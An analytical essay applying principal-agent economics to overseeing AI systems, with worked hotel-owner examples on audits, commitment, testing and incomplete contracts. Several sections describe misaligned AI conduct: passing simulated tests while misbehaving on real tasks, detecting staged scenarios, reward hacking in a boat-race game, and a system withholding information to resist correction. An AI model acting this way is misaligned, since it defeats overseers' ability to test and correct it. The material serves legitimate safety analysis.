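In the first box example, knowing Bob's goals exactly would not help Alice. If he values every result 4 more than she does, he always opens the box, as she would. If he values every result 3 less, he refuses too often. She learns something from his refusal, but the box is still worth 0.25 on average after he refuses, so she should open it anyway. If she knew which value he had ruled out, she would leave the box closed only when he had ruled out the 8.

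| What Alice observes | Her best average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Bob | 2 |
| Bob's goals | 2 |
| What Bob knows | 2.33 |

Reading the manager's beliefs would eliminate the owner's whole loss when she decides how much of the hotel to open. When his bias is 0.1, that is worth only 0.0087 to her, because delegating with a cap already recovers most of the value of his knowledge. When his bias is 0.5 or more, it is worth 0.083, the full value of his knowledge. Reading beliefs is therefore most valuable when the agent's goals differ most from the principal's, although such an agent may also have the most reason to prevent it.

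Sometimes the owner would need only a less intrusive power, the power to stop the manager from lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the agent can withhold information but cannot lie. The owner could then treat any vague answer as meaning the lowest demand consistent with it. The manager wants to open more than she does, so he would do better to tell her the exact figure. This works only if she is sure he knows it, since otherwise his silence might mean that he hadn't checked.

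The Anthropic experiment that found the word "spider" inside a model was a small step towards reading beliefs, because the word was a fact the model was using rather than a goal. Reading everything a system knows would be far harder and possibly very expensive. The principal would also have to understand what she read and judge whether it was true.

The principal might interpret a belief better than the agent does. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks her agent is badly underconfident. If it gives rain a 60 percent chance, she takes that to mean rain is certain. Suppose a bet pays 0.1 if it rains and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. The agent would refuse the bet, but the principal would accept it if she could read the agent's forecast.

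## What does observation itself cost?

So far we have assumed that the principal either observes something or doesn't, and that observing it is free. In practice, she has to hire an accountant, install cameras or spend an afternoon reading. The hotel owner loses 20 on average because she doesn't know her supplier's cost, so she would pay up to 20 to learn it. She may be able to pay far less, because she doesn't have to check every supplier to keep all of them honest.

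### Checking only the bad news

Suppose an owner puts money into a restaurant that a tenant runs. Each year's profit is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and only the tenant sees it. The owner can pay 5 for an audit that reveals the true figure. If she asks for 60 percent of the profit, she should collect 36 on average, but the tenant will report 20 every year unless she audits him.

Economists call this problem costly state verification, after Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). The paper shows that the tenant has to owe the same amount in every year without an audit. If he owed 60 after one unaudited report and 48 after another, he would always make the second report. The owner therefore has to audit whenever the tenant is supposed to pay less than that fixed amount. Under the 60 percent share, the owner has to audit in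 every year except the best one, and these audits cost 4 a year on average.

The owner could instead ask for a fixed 40. The tenant pays it whenever he can. When the profit is only 20, he admits it, and she audits him and takes the 20. She still collects 36 on average, but she audits only one year in five, at an average cost of 1. This contract is a loan in which the audit serves as bankruptcy. Laffont and Martimort credit Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig with a 1985 proof that the best contract takes this form if audits cannot be random.

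In Townsend's own model, the tenant dislikes risk and the other party partly insures him, so he may keep something in a bad year or even receive a payment. The same reasoning explains why insurance policies have deductibles. Customers bear small losses themselves, and the insurer pays to inspect only large ones.

### Checking at random

Townsend also found a weakness in this explanation of debt. Suppose the restaurant's profit is either 20 or 100, and the owner asks for 40 in a good year and everything in a bad one. An honest tenant keeps 60 in a good year. If he falsely reports a bad year, he keeps 80 without an audit and nothing with one. Auditing a quarter of the bad reports is enough to keep him honest, because 0.75 × 80 = 60. Townsend calls the advantage of random audits a major criticism of his own scheme, since the best contract is then no longer simple debt.

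Laffont and Martimort add random audits to their supplier model. Suppose the hotel owner offers the first-best orders, 16 units for 64 or 12 units for 96. A low-cost supplier gains 48 by claiming to have high costs. If the owner audits a fraction a of high-cost claims and fines a liar F, the supplier tells the truth if

a × F ≥ 48

The principal doesn't need to audit low-cost claims, because a high-cost supplier would lose money by making one. Suppose an audit costs 10 and always reveals the supplier's true cost, and that half of all suppliers have high costs.

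| Fine for lying | High-cost claims audited | Average cost of audits | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| 48 | 100% | 5 | 95 |
| 64 | 75% | 3.75 | 96.25 |
| 480 | 10% | 0.5 | 99.5 |

With a fine of 480, the owner recovers nearly all of the 20 she loses when type is hidden. Nobody lies, so nobody pays the fine, and raising it costs neither side anything. Laffont and Martimort call this the maximal punishment principle and credit it to David Baron and David Besanko. Economists also associate rare checks and heavy penalties with Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. Townsend notes that if the punishment can be severe enough, the principal can bring the chance of a check as close to zero as she likes, but not to exactly zero.

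Random checks may work even better on an agent that dislikes risk, because lying makes its payoff uncertain. Laffont and Martimort cite a 1989 insurance model by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png that uses this effect.

Rare checks work only if penalties are large. If the owner can take no more than 20 from a liar, she can't remove the whole gain of 48 from lying even by auditing every claim. She does best to cut the high-cost order back to 8 units and audit every high-cost claim, which lowers the low-cost supplier's rent from 32 to 12 and gives her an average profit of 85. If she can take less than 10, an audit costs more than it saves, and her average profit falls back to 80. A fine of any size also fails to deter an AI system that doesn't care about money.

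Laffont and Martimort also consider a principal who can take back only what the liar gained. If audits become more expensive as she makes them more thorough, she stops short of certain detection and orders from the high-cost supplier until

S′(q₂) = θ₂ + [ν/(1 − ν)](1 − a)(θ₂ − θ₁)

This is the earlier second-best formula with the distortion multiplied by 1 − a. Better audits reduce the waste as well as the rent, because the principal doesn't have to cut the order as much to discourage lying.

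Heavy penalties are also riskier when auditors make mistakes. Suppose one in fifty audits of an honest high-cost supplier wrongly accuses it. The supplier then has a 1.5 percent chance of losing 64 under the smaller fine and a 0.2 percent chance of losing 480 under the larger one. Its expected loss is 0.96 in both cases, but a risk-averse supplier would want more compensation for facing the larger fine.

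Some principals lack auditors rather than money. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a budget among many agents but can audit only some of them. Each agent wants as much of the budget as possible. The principal's best plan combines random audits of particular claims with allocations that differ from those she would choose if she knew the truth.

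### Why carry out the audit?

If the threat of an audit deters lying, only suppliers with high costs will claim to have them. The owner then has no reason to spend 10 on an audit, because she already knows that the claim is true. But if suppliers expect her to skip the audit, those with low costs will lie. Laffont and Martimort therefore assume that she can commit to auditing, and point out that she will regret the commitment each time she has to keep it.

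If the owner can't commit to auditing, she will audit only if enough suppliers lie to make it worthwhile. Suppose the fine is 64 and goes to her. In equilibrium, nearly a fifth of low-cost suppliers claim high costs, so about 16 percent of high-cost claims are false. An audit then brings in 10 on average, which equals its cost. The owner audits three quarters of high-cost claims, as before, but there are more of them, and her average profit falls from 96.25 to 94.8. If the fine went to the state instead, audits would bring her nothing, so her threat to audit would not be credible.

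Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, derives the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to auditing. She audits more often than a principal who can commit, and the agent earns no rent whether its costs are high or low. She also asks the high-cost agent to produce more than in the first best, whereas a principal who cannot audit asks for less. Asking for more output can help her if the fine for lying rises with output, because she then collects more when she catches a lie.

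The same difficulty arises when the principal pays to observe effort. *On the Role of Commitment in a Class of Signaling Problems* (Jost, 1994) studies a principal who cannot make pay depend on the result, but can pay to see whether the agent worked. She will check only if checking costs her no more than not checking. She therefore has to pay an unchecked agent more than one she finds working, by an amount equal to the cost of the check.

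The risk-averse agent from the earlier project would work for a flat 25 if the owner could observe its effort. Suppose instead that a check costs 20 and the owner pays nothing to an agent she finds idle.

| | Chance of a check | Pay if found working | Pay if not checked | Owner's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can commit to checking | 32% | 39.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| She cannot | 50% | 16 | 36 | 36 |

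With commitment, an agent that has worked benefits from a check because it brings a bonus, but without commitment, even a hardworking agent is better off unchecked. If checks were almost free, the owner would check 40 percent of the time in both cases. As they become more expensive, she checks less often if she can commit and more often if she cannot. Without commitment, the rising premium for unchecked work forces down the pay for an agent found working, so each check gives the agent less reason to work.

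A principal can sometimes solve this problem by giving the decision to someone else. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considers a government that cannot commit to a policy for tax audits. The government can put a manager in charge and tie the manager's pay to publicly observable totals, which lets it do as well as a government that can commit. *Mediated audits* describes another solution, in which the agent reports to a mediator who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the principal knows when deciding whether to audit.

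An intermediary can also make matters worse. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) models an auditor whom the agent can bribe. If bribery is easy enough, the auditor is useless to a principal who cannot commit, and even very stiff penalties for fraud do not make audits worthwhile.

### Tests that look like the real task

An AI system that ignores fines may still care about the chance to act. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a principal whose only threat is to withhold that chance. Her AI system may be aligned with her or misaligned, and she cannot punish it, restrict its options or observe its goals. She can only test it on simulated tasks before deciding whether to give it the real one.

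A misaligned system that can recognize tests behaves well until they are over, so the principal learns nothing. To prevent this, she makes the tests look exactly like the real task and resets the system's memory after each one. The system knows her plan but can't tell whether a given task is real. It can choose only how often to behave well, and that frequency is the same for the tests and the real task.

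Suppose a misaligned system gains R from misbehaving on the real task, loses 1 from behaving well on it, and gets 0 if the principal never uses it. She will use it only if it behaves well in all N tests. If it behaves well with probability p, its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]

The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it expects from the real task. A system that always misbehaves never gets the task, while one that always behaves well gets it but then has to do what the principal wants. The best choice for the system lies between the two:

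p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Suppose half of all systems are misaligned and R is 1. Good conduct on the real task is worth 10 to the hotel owner, and bad conduct costs her 20. Without tests, she would lose 5 on average by using a system, so she doesn't use one.

| Tests | Misaligned system behaves well on each task | It passes every test | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 3.44 |
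| 2 | 33% | 11% | 4.44 |
| 3 | 38% | 5% | 4.77 |
| 5 | 42% | 1% | 4.95 |

As the number of tests grows, a misaligned system behaves well more often, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But it also has more chances to slip, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always stronger. The owner's gain approaches 5, which is what she would get if she could see which systems were aligned and use only those. Their model doesn't include a cost for testing. If each test cost 0.2, the owner would stop after three, because a fourth would add only 0.13 to her gain.

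Tests can also improve the conduct of a misaligned system that the owner uses. Suppose R is 4, and the owner loses only 10 from bad conduct. A misaligned system is then willing to behave well up to 80 percent of the time if it can misbehave the rest of the time. If the owner runs many tests and promises to use any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 80 percent, a misaligned system will behave well slightly more often than she requires. It will earn her about 6 on average, and her average gain across both kinds of system will be about 8, compared with 5 if she rejected every misaligned system.

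This second benefit disappears if she cannot commit. She would use a system that behaved well 80 percent of the time whatever the tests had found, so it would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, a misaligned system behaves well half the time, which makes using it worth zero to her, and her gain is 5. She can still screen out misaligned systems without commitment, because she gains nothing by using a system that has failed and expects to gain from one that has passed enough tests.

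The memory resets are essential to this. Suppose the system remembers everything, and the owner runs a random number of tests, from zero to nine, without telling it how many. A misaligned system will misbehave on the first task in case it is real, so she catches it nine times out of ten. But the plan requires her to use an untested system one time in ten, which she would prefer not to do. Chen and colleagues prove that if she cannot commit to the plan in advance, such tests let her do no better than acting on her initial beliefs.

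Screening can still work if the system gets hints about whether a task is real, as long as every hint also appears regularly in tests. A sign that appeared only in real tasks would defeat the method, because a misaligned system could behave well until it appeared. This may be a serious limitation. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" during a staged scenario. If a model detects something artificial in every test, the absence of anything artificial identifies a task as real.

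The principal must also be able to simulate the task and judge the result. Chen and colleagues cite the proof of a mathematical conjecture as an example of work that is easy to check, but they are less confident about valuable work that involves long-term planning. They add that a misaligned system might behave worse if it expected a similar system to replace it after a failure, and that repeatedly running a system with altered memories may be wrong if its welfare matters.

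### Limiting the damage instead

A principal who cannot detect a misaligned system may still be able to limit what it can influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who uses an AI system to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. Her payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who does not. She chooses which facts about the patients the system may use, without knowing how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The system either fully shares her goals or tries to do as much harm as possible.

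Suppose the principal knows from past data that 25 patients in 100 need the treatment. She can reject any report that contradicts this, but a false report may fit the data as well as a true one. If she gives the system a fact that separates one patient from the other 99, it can persuade her to treat only that one, so she gains 1 at best and loses 1 at worst. If the fact separates 25 patients from the other 75, she could gain 25 by treating exactly the right people or lose 25 by treating exactly the wrong ones.

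The limit works less well when the designer's own data are less informative. If 50 patients in 100 need treatment, a system that can single out one patient can plausibly justify treating either that patient or the other 99. Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer who grows more worried about the worst case should withdraw information first for groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment, and last for evenly divided groups, where her own data are least informative.

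This approach needs no tests, and the system's memory doesn't matter. But the designer gives up good advice when the system is aligned with her. Fudenberg and Liang regard their approach as a complement to testing. A designer could use tests to reject some misaligned systems and then limit the harm from any that passed.

### Reading everything

The principal might try to avoid both tests and limits by reading everything the agent does, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this would defeat the purpose of delegating. The paper discusses systems in which one AI divides a job among several others, called sub-agents, and combines their answers. To be fully informed, the supervising AI would have to process every document the sub-agents retrieved, every tool they used and every step of their reasoning.

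A human supervisor may take longer to read all this than to do the job. An AI supervisor can read much faster, but it can hold only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long texts. Rauba and colleagues conclude that without such limits there would be little reason to delegate.

That conclusion is too strong, because people also delegate when someone else is better at the job, and checking work is often quicker than doing it. If a job would take the hotel owner ten hours and reading a complete record of it takes two, delegating still saves her eight. The argument applies best to work that is as hard to follow as to do, or to a supervisor with so many sub-agents that it can't read all their records.

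The owner can also choose to read only a sample of an AI system's work. But if the system, unlike her suppliers, doesn't respond to the prospect of a check, reading a random tenth of its work will reveal only about a tenth of its harmful acts.

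## What if the principal can see something but not prove or specify it?

When economists call an agent's conduct observable, they may mean that the principal can see it, can prove it to a court, or could have described it in a contract beforehand. The hotel owner could see and describe the cold welcome at the front desk, but not prove it. If her manager lets a film crew take over the lobby for a week, she can prove it, but the contract doesn't mention film crews because nobody thought of them.

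### Renegotiating before the result is known

A principal who sees effort but can't prove it in court can sometimes still reach the first best, as Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991. The principal has to see the effort before anyone knows the result, and the court has to be able to verify the result. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, explain the method and repair one of the original proofs.

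The risk-averse agent from the earlier project has utility equal to the square root of its pay. When its effort was hidden, the owner paid 36 after success and 1 after failure, an average of 29 instead of a flat 25. Now suppose she can see the effort but the court can't.

The owner and the agent sign the contract, which pays the agent either 36 or 1, and the owner then sees whether the agent works or idles. If it works, it has an 80 percent chance of getting 36, and this gamble is worth as much to it as a certain 25. She offers it 25 instead, and it accepts, which saves her an average of 4. If it idles, its chance of getting 36 is only 40 percent and the gamble is worth only 9 to it, so she offers 9.

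| | Average cost of the original contract | Flat pay the agent would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent worked | 29 | 25 |
| Agent idled | 15 | 9 |

The agent therefore gets 25 for working and 9 for idling, as though a court had enforced a clause about effort. Since √25 − 2 = √9, the agent is just willing to work. The court never learns what the agent did. It only has to be ready to enforce the original contract if the principal and agent fail to agree on a new one.

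This version gives the owner all the bargaining power when they renegotiate. If they split the saving evenly instead, the agent gets 27 for working or 12 for idling, and it would rather idle. Edlin and Hermalin prove that under fairly general conditions the owner can restore the first best by widening the gap between pay for success and pay for failure in the original contract. Working then has a bigger effect on what she will pay to get out of that contract. But the gap may have to be very wide. In this example, even paying nothing after a failure is not quite enough, so the agent would have to owe her money if it failed. Edlin and Hermalin warn that courts might treat such a term as an invalid penalty. Their proof also assumes that past effort doesn't affect the bargaining. If working hard left the agent too tired to haggle, it might do better to idle.

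This method works only if the principal has seen the agent's effort. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies a principal who renegotiates at the same point without having seen it. Once the agent has acted, she still wants to remove its risk. But if she were sure that the agent had worked, she would offer it 25 regardless of its actual effort, and an agent that expected this would idle. In equilibrium, the agent randomizes between working and idling.

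### Asking both parties to report

The parties may instead be unable to prove something about the task, such as its cost. Suppose the hotel owner and her supplier sign a contract before either knows whether each unit will cost 4 or 8 to make. Later they both find out, but the court doesn't. If the owner waited to make an offer until they knew the cost, she would still buy the first-best quantity, but the supplier might by then be able to demand half the gains, leaving her with 50 on average instead of 100.

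Laffont and Martimort show that the owner can avoid this loss if the court will enforce a contract based on what the two parties tell it. Each of them reports the cost without knowing what the other has reported. The following terms would work here:

| | Owner reports 4 | Owner reports 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports 4 | 16 units for 64 | 16 units for 120 |
| Supplier reports 8 | No units, and the supplier pays 1 | 12 units for 96 |

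If the cost is 4, the supplier does better by reporting 4 whatever the owner reports. It breaks even instead of losing 1 if she reports 4, and gains 56 instead of 48 if she reports 8. The owner can work this out, so she also reports 4 and earns 128 instead of 72. If the cost is 8, both report 8 for similar reasons. The owner earns 100 on average, and the supplier bears no risk. If she instead sold the supplier the right to deliver for a fixed 100, it would gain or lose 28.

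The payment of 120 prevents a shared lie by giving the supplier a reason to submit a different report from the owner's. If the court only cancelled the deal when the reports differed, both parties might report 8 when the cost was 4. The supplier would make 48, and the owner would agree to the lie because getting 72 is better than getting nothing.

Eric Maskin found a condition that an outcome must meet before simultaneous reports can guarantee it. If a change in the facts calls for a new outcome, at least one party must find the old outcome less attractive than before, compared with some alternative. The supplier's orders meet this condition because its cost affects which orders it prefers. Many ordinary arrangements don't meet it, and *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, gives the example of firms that pay more to workers with better outside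 options.

In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that the parties can achieve almost any outcome if they take turns reporting what they know. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the scheme in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) with a buyer who has agreed to pay whatever an item is worth to her. Suppose the buyer is a hotel owner, the item is a booking system, and both she and the seller know whether it is worth 14 or 10 to her.

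The owner states a value. If she says 14, she pays 14. If she says 10, she pays 10 unless the seller challenges her. After a challenge, she pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and may then buy the system for 6. If she buys it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If she refuses, the seller also pays the outsider 9, and a coin toss decides who keeps the system.

If the system is worth 14 and the seller challenges the owner, she will buy it, because she gains 8 by buying and only 7 on average from the coin toss. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a lie and 10 by letting it pass. A lie would cost the owner 1 overall, so she tells the truth and breaks even. If the system is worth only 10, she would refuse to buy after a challenge, because the coin toss is worth 5 to her and buying is worth 4. The seller would then lose its 9, so it doesn't challenge an honest report.

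Aghion and colleagues show that very small doubts can undo this scheme. Suppose each party has private evidence of the value that is almost always right, the owner's evidence is more reliable than the seller's, and the owner always tells the truth. If she says 10 when the seller's evidence pointed to 14, the seller concludes that its evidence was wrong and doesn't challenge her. But then she can safely say 10 when the system is worth 14. So she can't always tell the truth in equilibrium, however small the doubt.

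With a slightly different pattern of doubt, there is an equilibrium in which the owner always says 10 and the seller never challenges her. Aghion and colleagues prove more generally that if an outcome fails Maskin's condition, any scheme in which the parties report in turn will have a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt. The contract with the supplier is more robust because the supplier does best by telling the truth, whatever it thinks the owner will report.

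The Bank of England paper would consider a narrower set of doubts, since each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. But honesty about the booking system breaks down under this kind of doubt, because the owner knows best what the system is worth to her. In a laboratory experiment, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found that the scheme failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases even when buyers and sellers knew the exact value (*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*).

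### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons contracts have gaps. People can't think of everything, and drafting more terms takes time and money. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. One party may also notice a gap and keep quiet because raising it would reveal something only they know.

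Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it matters who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The owner of an asset has this right over its use. Hart and Moore developed the theory further in 1990.

Suppose the hotel has a restaurant. Its chef could spend 6 on developing dishes that would add 10 to the restaurant's profit, and the hotel owner could spend 5 on promotion that would add 8. Each would see what the other had done, but neither could describe good dishes or good promotion well enough to put them in a contract. Whoever owns the restaurant can use his or her own improvement freely, while the other has to bargain afterwards over the use of theirs and gets half of the profit it adds.

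If the hotel owner owns the restaurant, the chef doesn't develop the dishes, because he would get only 5 for dishes that cost him 6. The hotel owner still does the promotion, for a net gain of 3. If the chef owns the restaurant, he develops the dishes, for a net gain of 4, but the hotel owner doesn't do the promotion, because she would get only 4 for promotion that cost her 5. With a complete contract they would make both improvements and gain 7. This is the hold-up problem, in which people hold back from investing because someone else can demand a share of the gain once they have spent the money. The chef should own the restaurant here, because his unwritten decisions matter slightly more.

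Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that rational parties could solve the problem with clever enough contracts, including reporting schemes like Moore and Repullo's. Hart and Moore replied that such contracts fail if the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Aghion and colleagues side with Hart and Moore for a different reason, which is that small doubts weaken the reporting schemes. They also show that ownership can help when the parties end up with private information, because a seller who owns the asset can do something else with it if the buyer makes a poor offer.

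### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to AI. A reward function assigns a value to each action an AI system might take in each situation, so it works like a contract. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for most of the reasons that contracts have gaps. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the same analogy between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards.

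They draw one lesson from the theory of ownership. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, which for an AI system would mean rewarding it for everything the principal cares about. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn rewards for advertising revenue and lose them for bad publicity. The system would then lose rewards for an offensive tag that a narrow measure of accuracy might treat as an ordinary mistake. But these broader measures are also incomplete, and a system could raise revenue in ways nobody wanted.

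Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more emphasis on the law and customs surrounding a contract. Suppose a person is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that a court and her employer would hold her responsible for breaking it, and that she would feel guilty. Law and custom supply the term missing from her contract. A robot given only the same reward would knock the vase over.

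"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" conjectures that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need AI systems that can consult norms outside the contract, as people do. Building in a fixed list of norms would not work, because the right answer depends on the setting. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment to dying patients, knocking over a vase on the way may not matter, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred.

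Their paper predates today's language models, which have probably learned from human writing much of what a furniture mover knows about vases. That makes it easier for a model to work out the missing term. The model also needs a reason to follow the term, which the human mover has partly because she fears the consequences of breaking it.

### Actions the principal never thought of

Leaving a gap is less dangerous if the principal knows that it is there. Nearly all agency models assume that she knows all of the agent's options, but a model can easily drop this assumption. Recall the agent that had no money and worked because the owner paid it 10 after a success. She expected to earn 12. Suppose the agent also has a trick that makes success certain and burdens it by only 1, but later costs her 50. The trick leaves the agent with 9, compared with 4 for honest work, so it uses the trick and she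 loses 35.

Critics say such a model teaches very little, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The owner loses 35 because the example gave the agent a trick that cost her 50 and assumed she didn't know about it. People disagree about whether advanced AI systems will have harmful options that their designers have missed, and the model assumes they will. Nobody can list those options in advance either, since designers who had the list would no longer be unaware of them.

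Robin Hanson disagrees. He points out that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow quite directly from the assumptions, yet economists find that model useful. He adds that ordinary agency relationships are full of things the principal hasn't thought of. If models that ignore this explained real cases badly, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. He thinks anyone who believes unawareness is important should build models that include it and show what they add.

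Hanson is right that a simple model can still be useful. Suppose the owner suspects that a trick like this exists but doesn't know what it is. If she pays no bonus, the agent idles, has no reason to use a trick, and earns her 10. If she pays the bonus, she earns 12 if there is no trick but is left with a loss of 35 if there is one, so she should drop the bonus once she thinks the chance of a trick is above about 4 percent. Even a slight suspicion can therefore justify weaker incentives. But the critics are right that she can't use the model to work out how likely a trick is or how bad it would be.

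### A principal who needs no court

A principal who can halt or alter an AI system herself can act on what she sees without proving it to a court. If the system is cold to guests, the hotel owner can have it retrained or switch it off. She also doesn't need renegotiation or reporting schemes, which would probably fail with a system that doesn't care about money. She might still need a court in a dispute with the developer, for example if the system lacked an ability the developer had promised. Nobody holds her to her promises to the system, because no court enforces them.

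The principal still has to specify what she wants, but not all of it in advance. Her power to halt or alter the system gives her the right to decide whatever she left unspecified, so she can wait until a situation arises and then correct the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to parties who leave a contract incomplete because they plan to renegotiate it. The boat race was close to the best case for this approach, because anyone watching could see that the boat was going in circles and the mistake did no harm.

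Correction is harder if the system wants to keep its current reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects a change might withhold the information that would prompt it. They suggest that designers may have to buy out such a system, as one party to a contract buys out the other when it wants new terms. The original reward would then affect how much designers have to offer, so they should choose it with later changes in mind. A principal who could observe the system's goals would at least know that it had a reason to resist.

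A system may be completely open about its goals and conduct and still do something the principal would have forbidden if she had thought of it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does this very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People could monitor the whole process and still not realize they should have ruled it out until it was too late to stop.

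## Can the principal keep her promises to the agent?

A principal who can halt or alter an agent herself can enforce their agreement without a court, but then no court can make her keep her side of it. The owner who promised to audit her suppliers had a similar problem, because she preferred to skip each audit when it was due. A principal can just as easily regret a promise to pay the agent.

Suppose a job costs an agent 4 and yields 10 for the principal, who watches all of the work and has promised to pay 4 afterwards. Once the work is done, she has her 10 whether or not she pays. She is certain that the agent has earned the money, but that gives her no reason to hand it over. If they will never deal with each other again, she keeps the 4. The agent foresees this and doesn't work, so they forgo a joint gain of 6.

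### Promises that enforce themselves

The owner has a reason to pay if the agent can do the same job every year and will stop working once she cheats. Cheating then saves her 4 once and costs her 6 in every later year. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a gain of 1 next year is worth to her today. She pays if

6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ + … = 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4

which requires δ to be at least 0.4.

The discount factor δ depends on how patient she is and how likely the relationship is to continue. If she values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's and there is a 50 percent chance of another year, δ is 0.45 and she pays. If the chance of another year falls to 40 percent, δ is 0.36 and she cheats. When both sides know which year will be the last, the promise fails from the start. She won't pay in the last year, so the agent won't work then. She therefore loses nothing by cheating the year before,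 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Economists call such an arrangement a self-enforcing or relational contract. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, restate a theorem from their 1989 paper about when one can work. If conditions are the same in every period, the requirement is

δ/(1 − δ) × [q − c(q) − π − u] ≥ c(q)

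Here q is the value of the work to the principal and c(q) is its cost to the agent. Without each other, the principal would get π per period and the agent would get u. The principal in this model already observes the agent's performance perfectly, so better observation can't help her meet the condition.

If π and u are zero, the condition simplifies to c(q) ≤ δq. With a discount factor of 0.3, the owner and the agent could not agree on the job worth 10, but they could agree on a smaller one worth 7.5 that cost 2.25. If the owner could earn 3 a year without the agent, she would have less to lose by cheating, and δ would have to be at least 0.57 for the job worth 10. If she could immediately find another agent who hadn't heard about the breach, she would lose nothing by cheating, and no discount factor would be high enough.

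MacLeod and Malcomson show that only the total gain from continuing matters, because the parties can divide it as they like by changing when payments are made. Suppose δ is 0.4 and the agent is to receive 7 a year. The owner can't credibly promise to pay all of it afterwards, because refusing would save her 7 and lose her only 3 a year, which is worth 2 today. But she can pay 5 in advance and 2 afterwards. If the agent idled, it would save 4 but lose the payment of 2 and its own gain of 3 a year, also worth 2 today, so it is just willing to work.

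The threat to end the relationship is weak because both sides would gain by starting again after a breach. If the owner expects forgiveness, she will cheat. Eric van Damme solved this problem for a simpler game in 1989, and Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, applied the solution to agreements like this one. In this solution, the relationship continues after a breach, but the injured party receives all the later gains. An owner who had cheated would have to pay 10 a year in advance, which would leave her no better off than if the agent had left. The agent would not want to return to the old terms.

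Levin also studies agents whose effort or costs are hidden. The principal can't credibly promise very large rewards, so the best contract for hidden effort uses just two levels of pay. When costs are hidden, the best contract may have the agent supply the same inefficient effort whatever its costs. If the principal could observe effort and costs, she wouldn't need these compromises, but observing them wouldn't increase the amount she can be trusted to pay.

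### Hiding ability from a principal who will use it

A principal who can't commit may also learn less about the agent. Suppose the hotel owner plans to fit two kitchens, one this year and one next, and sees only the builder's bills. As before, a builder that saves 4 needs a fee of 7. A builder of type 20 can gain 1.5 by presenting bills of 18 instead of 16 to pass for type 22.

If the owner can commit herself, she offers the same terms for both kitchens, either a fee of 8.5 with bills of 16 or a fee of 7 with bills of 18. A type 20 builder then gains 1.5 on each kitchen without pretending to be type 22.

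If the owner can't commit, she will learn the builder's type from bills of 16 on the first kitchen and offer it only 7 for the second. The builder therefore wants both gains of 1.5 in advance, which raises the first fee to 10. But at that fee a type 22 builder would also present bills of 16. It would keep 5.5 after a burden of 4.5 from saving 6, and could then turn down the second kitchen and earn its usual 5 elsewhere. The owner could therefore no longer infer the builder's type from the bills.

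This is the ratchet effect, in which an agent that does well today faces tougher terms tomorrow and so has a reason to do less well today. With only two types, the principal could still tell them apart by offering more costly terms. But *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proves that when types vary continuously, no first-period terms will make every type reveal itself, because an agent that imitates a slightly less able one loses almost nothing now and gains noticeably more later. If the principal could commit, she would do best to offer the same terms in both periods and promise not to use what she had learned.

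Laffont and Tirole report that garment workers at Levi's hid finished work to avoid looking too productive. They add that a government often can't promise not to demand more from agents who prove productive, because it can't bind the next government.

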